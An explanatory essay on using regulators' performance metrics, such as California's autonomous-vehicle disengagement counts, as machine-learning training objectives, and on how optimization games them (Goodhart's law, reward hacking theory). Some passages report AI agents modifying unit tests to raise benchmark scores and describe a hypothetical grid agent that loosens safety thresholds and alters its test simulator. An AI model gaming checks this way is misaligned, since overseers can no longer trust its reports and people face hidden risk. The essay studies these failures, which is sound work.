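# Can regulators' performance metrics serve as training objectives without being gamed?

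## What regulators' metrics are and how they reach training

Governments regulate many products and services partly through numbers. Carmakers report exhaust emissions, employers compare how often they hire people from different groups, and companies with self-driving cars report crashes. A mandated metric is a number that a law, rule or official order defines and that a company must report or meet. Officials wrote most such metrics to inform themselves or to set a minimum. Developers can also use them to train machine learning systems. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system until some quantity, the training objective, rises or falls, and a developer can choose a mandated metric as that quantity. Anyone who writes or judges a metric then has to ask whether it will still measure what it did before it became a training objective.

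*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a regulation of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, required each company that tested autonomous vehicles on public roads to file an annual report summarizing its disengagements and giving the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. The rule defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

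Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put almost the same count into a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, they taught a small electric car with a single camera to follow its lane along 250 metres of road. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control, which they chose because it was general and easy to obtain. The car learned the task in a handful of training runs. Dividing the miles by the disengagements in the Californian reports also gives distance per takeover.

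### Three uses of one number

A mandated metric can serve as information, as a minimum standard or as a target to maximize. An official who collects a number for information reads it alongside other evidence and attaches no fixed consequence to it. Under a minimum standard, a company benefits from reaching the threshold but gains little by exceeding it. Under a target to maximize, the company benefits from every further improvement, so it keeps searching for more. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely one searches for whatever improves the score. It tends to be lowest when the metric serves as information and highest when it serves as a target.

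Regulators mix these uses. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), which summarizes a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, lists four uses of performance. Agencies use it to set legal requirements, to decide where to spend their enforcement effort, to sort companies into lighter or stricter tiers of rules, and to evaluate their own programmes. A company that hopes for fewer inspections therefore has a reason to improve a number even where no rule sets a minimum for it.

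Outsiders also use regulators' metrics in ways the rules do not specify. California collected disengagement counts for information and set no passing score. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog nevertheless treated the reports as a test that the cars had failed, citing among others Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one in about 5,100 miles. Developers objected that the count did not accurately measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). California has since removed the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful safety insights, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. By then, Kendall and his colleagues had already shown that distance between disengagements would also work as a target to maximize.

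### How developers train and choose a learned system

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into a decision. In machine learning, as Hadfield and Clark explain in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the programmer writes a learning algorithm that produces the rules from data. Those rules take the form of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have billions or even trillions of them. The algorithm, not a person, changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves the training objective.

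When there are examples with known answers, the objective is usually a loss, J(θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on them. Training means finding values of θ that make J(θ) small. For a hiring model, the loss might be the number of past applicants whose later job rating it predicted wrongly.

Driving has no answer sheet of that kind, so developers often use reinforcement learning. The system acts, receives a reward R at each step, and the algorithm adjusts it to raise the expected total

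V = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues set the reward to the car's forward speed and ended the run when the safety driver stepped in, so that the total came roughly to distance travelled. With their γ of 0.9, however, a metre gained twenty steps ahead counted for about an eighth of a metre gained at once. What a developer trains on is in practice a computable version of the reported number, and the two can already differ before anybody has tried to exploit the difference.

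Developers also shape a system through selection. The result of training depends on the data, the length of training, dozens of technical settings and, in part, chance, so they train several versions, test them and keep one. Kendall and colleagues picked their settings in a simulator, then trained on the road until the reward in separate test runs stopped rising.

### Four routes from the rule to the system

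A mandated metric can serve as the reward or loss in training, as a criterion for choosing training data or choosing among trained versions, or as a condition for release.

Developers' tools make the first route, which the lane-following car took, easy. *DriverGym* (2021) describes a training environment that computes evaluation metrics for driving frame by frame and lets developers combine them into a reward. Its evaluation counts front, side and rear collisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) collects reward terms from the research literature, including bonuses for each time step without a collision and penalties for traffic infractions, leaving the lane and coming too close to a pedestrian. A road-safety official would count many of the same things. But crashes are rare, so an algorithm penalized only for crashes gets very little feedback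 to learn from. Developers therefore add more frequent events, such as near misses. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, and it may stand in for a mandated metric that was itself a proxy for safety.

Regulators' metrics can also reach training less visibly, through the data. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, retrained a driving model that was running in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each time a human took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. The researchers used 11,162 of these segments to train a second model to score possible paths, treating the car's path in the six seconds before a takeover as an example of what to avoid. They warn that drivers often intervene too late or unnecessarily, so a model that copies the logs can learn to react late or unlearn a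 good manoeuvre. They therefore replaced a recorded path only where an alternative scored clearly higher. One source of alternatives was the driver's own correction, moved earlier.

The retrained model succeeded in 81.60 percent of test scenes, compared with 70.87 percent for the original and 75.30 percent for a model that simply imitated the logs. The team had reconstructed these scenes in simulation from real drives. The gain is more convincing because success in a scene is a different measure from the number of takeovers, although the models were tested in simulation rather than on roads. *TakeAD* (2025) reports a related method that fine-tunes a driving model on the moments when an expert takes over. Both projects used takeovers to select training data and to mark which of it was bad, so neither needed a takeover count in its reward.

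A rule can also apply directly to training data. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, China's safety standard for generative AI requires developers to filter illegal content out of their training data in several stages. They must then check a sample of the filtered data, and the share that passes, called the "sampling qualified rate", must meet a set minimum. Chinese industry analysts use the phrase "safe in, safe out" for the idea that safe training data leads to safe outputs.

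The remaining routes put pressure on a system even when nobody trains on the metric. One is the choice among versions. A company might train twenty driving models only on recordings of good human driving, then keep the one with the fewest takeovers on its test route. The takeover count was never used in training, but it determined which model was kept. Some of that model's lead will come from skill, and some from luck or from being suited to that particular route. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that keeping only the top scorers on a measure weakens its correlation with the goal among those that remain, and does so severely if the measure is occasionally very wrong.

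A legal condition for release selects models in a similar way. Hadfield and Clark describe the tests that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 for generative AI services. The developer writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set catches models that refuse everything, but the developer chooses the questions in both sets. A national version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so fast.

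A release test can exert selection pressure even without any training. Suppose the pass mark is 95 percent and a model would refuse 94 percent of all the questions it ought to refuse. On a random sample of 500, it will still reach 95 percent about one time in five. If a developer tests five such models, each on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. Developers also learn from each failure what to change next, so testing and revising until something passes is a search, even if people rather than an algorithm carry it out.

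### How a number improves

Gaming means improving a metric without a matching improvement in what it was meant to measure. The definition doesn't require intent, since the developer whose fifth model passed by luck may have acted in good faith, and a learning algorithm has no intentions.

Apart from luck, a reported number can improve because the system gets better, because activity shifts to where the metric does not reach, or because the counting changes. The lane-following car covered more ground between takeovers mainly because it learned to stay in its lane, which was the goal. Kendall and colleagues conceded, though, that a car with this reward might avoid harder manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, and build up distance on easier driving. A robotaxi that never makes a dangerous turn is safer, though less useful, but its number misleads readers who assume it covers turns the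 car never made.

The safety driver in the experiment had an "undo" command for takeovers that had nothing to do with bad driving, such as when another motorist wanted to use the road. The command discarded the run and restored the earlier model, which kept the car from learning from noise. It also left a person to judge which takeovers counted, much as the Californian definition left companies to judge which takeovers safety had required. A person or company that wanted a better number could excuse more takeovers.

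Organizations gamed metrics long before they had learning algorithms. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood of waiting-time targets in English emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, which moved the delay onto patients whom the target did not cover. Others made patients wait outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because people misremember how long they waited. Still, hospitals had much less reason to manipulate the survey results than the official figures.

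### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The usual name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

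The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. Goodhart's original is more useful for drafting a rule. He described a regularity that tends to give way under pressure, so a drafter can ask how much pressure there is and how far the regularity will give way. Strathern's version is absolute, and taken literally it would rule out every standard that a regulator ever set.

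Campbell's law, from the same decade, is similar to Goodhart's. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart was concerned with a number that stops being informative, whereas Campbell held that the institution being measured, such as a hospital, suffers too.

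Both men had people in mind, but Thomas and Uminsky extend the argument to machines. They reason that training a deep-learning model consists of improving a numerical objective, so the measure is by definition the target. Any risks that come with targets should then grow as the optimizer gets better.

### What advocates and critics expect

Regulating by measured results nevertheless has a long tradition of support. Performance-based regulation specifies an outcome and lets the company choose how to reach it, whereas a prescriptive rule tells the company what equipment to install or what steps to take. Coglianese and Nash trace the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 directs federal agencies to prefer performance objectives wherever feasible. Supporters usually argue that companies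 know their own business, will find the cheapest way to reach the goal, and can adopt new technology without waiting for officials to rewrite the rule.

Machine learning strengthens this case in some respects. Officials who cannot read a model's billions of parameters can hardly prescribe them, but they can count what the system does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper, adds that under an outcome-based rule a regulator need not decide what "reasonable care" would mean for a machine, since the same test applies to machines and people. A learned system also needs some training objective, and the company will choose its own if the law does not set one.

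*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a scheme based on measured outcomes. The government sets the outcomes, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators. Each AI company must hire one. The private regulators compete on cost and on their technology for supervising clients, such as software that searches driving data for risky behaviour. The government audits results and can withdraw a licence. In the later article, Hadfield and Clark concede that a private regulator might help its clients cheat, and they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. They hope that rivals would expose cheats. The quality of the metrics matters more under this scheme because it gives private regulators, as well as AI companies, a commercial interest in them.

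Among critics of metrics, Thomas and Uminsky argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, and that people can and will game it. They recommend using several metrics at once, adding qualitative accounts and involving those whom the system affects. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who has studied performance standards for two decades, is a more reluctant critic. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), he recalls an American standard that required child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled to open the containers too, and many who succeeded left them open, which put some children at greater risk of poisoning. For AI, Coglianese and Crum now favour management-based regulation in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), under which companies must assess their own risks and plan how to handle them.

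Both sides are more confident than the evidence justifies. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that the reasons for preferring performance standards were largely theoretical, with little research on how the standards work in practice. Thomas and Uminsky collected cases in which metrics went wrong, which show that metrics can fail but not how often they do. Few of those cases involve a metric set by a regulator.

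In practice, the camps disagree about how close a metric can get to the harm itself. A count of road deaths comes close, while a count of takeovers is much further away. Making a rule more precise tends to move it further from its purpose. Coglianese and Nash compare two rules for plants beside a railway. One requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, and the other requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The first states the purpose, but someone has to judge each case. An algorithm can optimize for the second as written, but a dry thicket three feet and one inch from the track would satisfy that rule.

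## How optimization separates a metric from its purpose

A gap like the one between the railway's three-foot rule and fire risk can widen under optimization in several ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, more data reduces the effect of chance on a crash rate, but it won't stop a company from reclassifying its crashes. Anyone who drafts a metric therefore has to work out which kind of failure to expect.

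### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In its basic model, a regulator cannot directly observe its goal, G, so it accepts whatever scores above a threshold on a metric, M.

The regressional form comes from noise. No metric matches the goal exactly, so selecting for a high M also selects for whatever pushes M above G. An agency that licenses the driving system with the fewest crashes in a short trial will probably pick one that was both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

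The extremal form appears when selection moves systems outside the range in which anyone has observed M and G together. Human drivers who seldom brake hard may well be safer, but a system trained to minimize hard braking may fail to brake hard when a child runs into the road. The relationship between M and G may have been curved all along and only looked straight over the range of the data. It may also change past a certain point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, and its readings then stop tracking wind damage.

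In the causal form, someone raises M by means other than raising G. Suppose firms with more hours of safety training have fewer accidents because careful managers both provide training and maintain the machines. A rule that mandates more hours will raise the hours everywhere, but careless managers will still neglect the machines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a model that learns to raise its score by writing longer answers does not become more informative.

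The adversarial form needs a second party that knows the metric and has goals of its own, like the English hospitals that relabeled stretchers as beds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this form because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their own scoring. That assumption is no longer safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites reports of AI agents that modified unit tests, the small checks a program has to pass, to improve their benchmark results.

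The forms often occur together, but a larger sample reduces only the regressional one. Detecting an extremal failure requires data from unusual systems, and detecting a causal one requires changing M and observing G. An adversarial failure may go undetected without an audit.

### What selection costs when errors are ordinary

The simplest model of the regressional form is

M = G + error.

Suppose G and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agency tests 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest M. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 on M and 2.3 on G. If the agency could select on G directly, the winner would average about 3.2 on G.

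The winner's G is half its M because the goal and the error vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of any score. In general,

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the agency halved the standard deviation of the error, the winner would average about 2.9 on G.

If the same winner were tested again, with fresh errors, it would score about 2.3 on average. Retesting is therefore an easy way to find out how much of a score was luck. It does not reveal an error that is a lasting feature of the system, such as unusually good performance on one test route, because the second test will repeat it.

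Selection still helped a lot in this example, since a candidate picked at random would average 0. A wider search helps more. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9 on M and 3.4 on G. M overstates G by more as the search widens, but G never falls, and this is the best theoretical case for treating measured outcomes as targets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the correlation weakens among top scorers, but it weakens extremely slowly when the errors are normally distributed.

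Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case: M tells one less and less about which top scorer is best, while G keeps rising. They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If G has variance a, the error has variance b and the two have covariance c, then the average G of candidates above a high threshold m grows roughly as

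m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

As long as the goal varies more than the error, this is positive and G rises with the threshold. A negative covariance can help, because good candidates then tend to score too low on M, so a candidate needs a better G to reach the same score.

### When the errors have heavier tails than the goal

This depends on very large errors being very rare. An error ten times the standard deviation practically never happens under a normal distribution, but it happens now and then under a power law, which has a much heavier tail. A wide search will then find such an error.

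El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where G lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. As the threshold on M rises, the average G of the selected candidates first rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to the average of all candidates. This happens because G cannot exceed 1. A candidate with an M of 5 must have an error of at least 4, and errors that large are about as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one.

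A small change to the normal model has a similar effect. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has a loophole that adds 10 points to M and nothing to G. The winner's average G then depends on how widely the agency searches:

| Candidates tested | Winner's G with normal errors only | Winner's G with the rare loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

A search of 100 usually misses the loophole, while a search of 3,000 nearly always finds it. The metric is no less accurate than before for 999 candidates in 1,000, and its overall correlation with the goal has barely changed. (Much larger searches do somewhat better again, because the agency can then choose among many candidates that all have the loophole.)

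When errors are heavy-tailed and M and G have a correlation of ρ, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a regulator keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. That is nearly half of them at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Safely picking only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But with normal errors, the rough limit they give works out to about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a metric will remain reliable under optimization unless one also knows something about the tails of the error distribution.

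Whether the metric M remains a good guide to the goal depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang modeled both with power laws, M remained an excellent guide if the goal had the heavier tail. Even if the error had the heavier tail, the harm in their example began only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

The harm is greater if the worst systems also have the most erratic errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which G then falls without limit as M rises. The result depends on how the error relates to G as well as on how heavy its tail is. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low values of G, and G falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

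Optimization may be especially likely to separate a metric from its purpose in systems that change their surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift the user's tastes. They scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated this shift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The highest score on the true goal was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure got 986 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for a model with one invented user.

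Nobody in this literature has measured the tails of official metrics, but the way a metric is computed gives some idea of them. Ratios with a small count in the denominator are an obvious risk. A company that records one takeover instead of two doubles its miles per takeover, and a company that records none has an infinite score. Metrics that a single decision can change a lot are also risky, whether that decision is which crashes to count or whether to use software that recognizes the test. The share of correct answers on thousands of randomly drawn questions is safer, because no one answer can change it much. But averaging removes only errors that are independent of each other, so a trick that works on every question would still distort the score.

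### What happens when a system trains on a proxy

Training can keep producing new systems in whatever direction raises the score, whereas selection only chooses among existing ones. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how often pursuing a higher score through training worsens performance on the metric's intended goal.

The experiments used small simulated worlds: grids that an agent crosses to reach a corner, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and randomly generated environments. In each world, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them in different proportions to get ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They applied increasing optimization pressure to each proxy, starting from random behaviour, and tracked the true reward. Across 30,400 data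 points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

In about four experiments out of five, fully optimizing the wrong reward did not produce this decline. That figure depends on how far from the true reward the researchers set their proxies, so it does not predict what would happen with regulators' metrics. The researchers generated proxies randomly and regulators choose theirs with more care, but a real driving system has far more ways to raise a score than an agent on a 14-by-14 grid.

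Their explanation is geometric. One can describe any policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, so the total reward increases steadily in one direction through the solid. The true reward and the proxy each have such a direction, with some angle between the two.

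Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When some frequency reaches its limit, the path hits a face of the solid and can only continue along it in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path again. The risk that the true reward falls is therefore larger when the angle is wide and when training is long. The lane-following car would first learn to stay in its lane, and might later learn to avoid difficult roads.

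The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can track how much the proxy improves per unit of change in behaviour and stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate available before any face got in the way. If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the rate falls below half. In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline in true reward. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could start to fall. The rule no longer guarantees against a decline if the actual angle is wider than θ.

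To estimate θ, someone has to assess how well at least a sample of systems meets the goal itself, for example through expert judgement. A regulator also cannot decide when a company stops training, but it can stop giving credit for further improvement.

### Why no simple proxy is safe against every system

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy that would avoid this problem. A proxy is hackable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy score never lowers the true reward.

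In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

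When policies can involve chance, nearly every proxy is hackable, meaning that some policy beats another on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy. (If they don't, they already disagree about some pair.) Suppose also that some policy gets 60 percent of the way from worst to best on the proxy but only 40 percent on the true reward. Tossing a coin to choose between the best and worst policies gets 50 percent of the way on both, so the original policy beats the coin toss on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. To rule this out, the two percentages must match for every policy, and then the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly like the true reward or give every policy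 the same score. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not avoid the problem.

The definition is too strict to serve as a drafting standard, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no training run would ever find the policies that exploit it. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle score badly on dishes because it was solving climate change, but nobody needs to guard against that. If the policies are limited to a finite list, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Whether a metric can be gamed therefore depends on both the metric and the systems companies are able to build.

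### Work that the metric leaves out

The robot with the one-room proxy neglects two rooms because the proxy doesn't count them. Economists studied the same problem in people much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for results then encourages hard work but also draws attention away from the unmeasured tasks. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

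For two tasks, one measured and one not, the best strength of the incentive on the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured effort the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The incentive should be stronger if the two tasks help each other, which makes the fraction negative, and weaker or even absent if they compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the last case for a building contractor whose punctuality the client can measure but whose care and courtesy the client cannot. If the job is worth nothing without care, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality.

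The evidence offered for this theory comes from business. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and will look after it anyway, whereas a manager on commission might let it run down. The pattern fits the theory but could have other causes.

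The result relies on people doing some of the unmeasured work for its own sake, which a learning algorithm doesn't do. If the training objective omits a task and the system could score higher by neglecting it, training will tend to push the system towards neglect. Developers can compensate by starting from a model that imitates good human work, or by adding terms to the objective. Companies do have other motives, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations. Weakening a mandated metric may therefore improve what a company does overall, but if the metric is removed from the training objective, something else has to train the system to do the work it covered.

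Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that constraints can replace incentives. An employer who cannot reward careful work can at least forbid the activities that compete with it. For a driving system, that could mean specifying the roads and hours it must serve, so that it cannot improve its safety figures by declining difficult trips.

### When optimizing a proxy is safe

Since no proxy is safe in every case, recent theory uses a weaker standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the trained system with a base policy, such as the system already in use, and counts the result as reward hacking only if the true reward is lower than under that policy. This is closer to what an official wants to know. Using a crash metric should not make the roads more dangerous than they are now, even if the metric would rank some conceivable cars incorrectly.

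Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee of this kind:

true gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the existing system, and P is the improvement in the proxy, in standard deviations. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new system's mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. An improvement of one standard deviation requires a χ² of at least 1. For that improvement, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a gain in true reward until χ² reaches about 5.3. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee ends at about 1.3, which leaves a company little room to change its system.

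The guarantee covers only situations and actions that the old system sometimes produced. If a new car does something no earlier car did, the correlation carries no information about it. Liu and colleagues also train systems to do well under the worst true reward that the known correlation allows. In five simulated environments, these systems had better worst-case results than systems trained with an earlier method that only penalized departures from the old behaviour.

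However, staying close to existing behaviour is not enough when a metric is wrong about ordinary behaviour, although it does protect against errors about unfamiliar behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a toy problem with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies whose largest errors are the same size. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start. Training on it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then heavy optimization lowers it to 0.40. Selecting the top scorer has a similar effect, with a final value near 0.10. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and training on it lowers the true reward from the beginning. A method that can adjust only one setting, within limits, ends with a true reward of 0.60 on the first proxy and 0.04 on the second.

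Training on a proxy sometimes brings a larger gain than training on the goal itself. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies a common method in which developers keep the runs that passed a test and train the system to imitate them. With this method, the gain from a proxy test divided by the gain from a test of real success equals the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the choice of action affects the chance of passing the proxy test, relative to its effect on real success. The second is the correlation between those two effects. Suppose actions have three times as much relative influence on near misses as on crashes, and the correlation is 0.5. Training the system to avoid near misses then brings 1.5 times the gain of training it to avoid crashes. If the correlation is negative, training it to avoid near misses does harm. The correlation describes the system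 before training, so someone needs to check it again after each round.

Marklund and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result, proving that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to disaster unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In their hypothetical example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

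Their conditions are strong. The agent knows its environment fully, and in the basic version, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. They also prove a more hopeful counterpart, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with little information about the goal, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than not optimizing at all. A regulator cannot learn from the theorem which proxy to use or how much to optimize it.

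### Questions to put to a draft

- How far would the top score fall if someone measured the same system again on new data? If it would fall a long way, the draft needs a larger minimum sample or a compulsory retest.
- How much could one event, one classification or one piece of code change the score? If it could outweigh the usual difference between a good system and a bad one, the drafter can cap its effect or refuse to publish a ratio until the count is large enough.
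- Among which systems did anyone observe that the metric tracks the goal? Data on human drivers or on last year's models may not carry over to what companies can build now. It is worth checking first whether the metric is right about the most common behaviour.
- If a company raised the number on purpose, would the goal improve? A correlation cannot settle this, but a pilot in which some companies change their practice and others do not might.
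- What would a company do to raise the number if it could not improve the system at all? People who have worked in the industry can usually answer this in an afternoon, and each answer points to a definition to tighten or a record to audit.
- What valuable work does the number leave out, and who would still have a reason to do it? If the answer is nobody, the draft needs a second metric, a constraint or a weaker incentive.
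- How many versions will developers try, and at what point does a better score stop being worth having? A metric that works for comparing five systems a year may fail when a company can generate and test thousands overnight.

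## Choosing what to count: California's disengagement reports

California collected disengagement reports for more than a decade and dropped them in 2026. Most of their problems came from the choice of what to count.

### What the rule counted

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) created the reporting requirement in 2014 and amended it in 2018. According to the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for a 2025 draft reform, the department used the reports to talk with companies about their systems' problems and how to fix them.

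Under Section 227.50 of the California DMV's regulations, a switch out of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected, or if safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". For a car without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the switch.

For each disengagement, companies had to report the type of road, whether the car had a driver at the time, who or what initiated the disengagement, and what caused it, in language a non-technical reader could follow. But they did not have to break down their monthly mileage by type of road, so a reader could learn that most of a company's disengagements happened on city streets, but not whether its cars did worse there or simply drove more miles there.

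Whether safety required a takeover depends on what the car would have done without one, which nobody can observe. The test driver has to judge within seconds, and the company later decides whether the event fits the definition. Human drivers initiated most of the recorded disengagements. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) cites an analysis of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, of which drivers initiated 75 percent. In a later set of 5,731 from 2022 and 2023, they initiated 86 percent.

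Every disengagement also counted equally in the total. In October 2021, the driving system of a Pony.ai test car shut down because of a rare rounding error, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the definition, this counted as one disengagement, the same as a precautionary takeover at walking pace.

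### From a report to a ranking

Outsiders used miles per disengagement to rank the companies. Consumer Watchdog compared Waymo's one disengagement in about 5,100 miles with Delphi's 178 in 3,125 miles, or one in about 18. Skokan and Mareček describe a scheme that goes further and sets a threshold, treating a ratio of distance to disengagements above 2,000 as a sign of more advanced automation.

The disengagement figures vary too much to reflect only how well the cars drove. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* that studies of the Californian data found anywhere from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Skokan and Mareček counted 100,018 disengagements in the reports of twelve companies from 2015 to 2022. Apple reported 83,423 of them with 274 vehicles, and Waymo 1,181 with 1,978 vehicles. A gap of that size suggests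 that the two companies were counting different things, though Apple's cars may well have been worse too.

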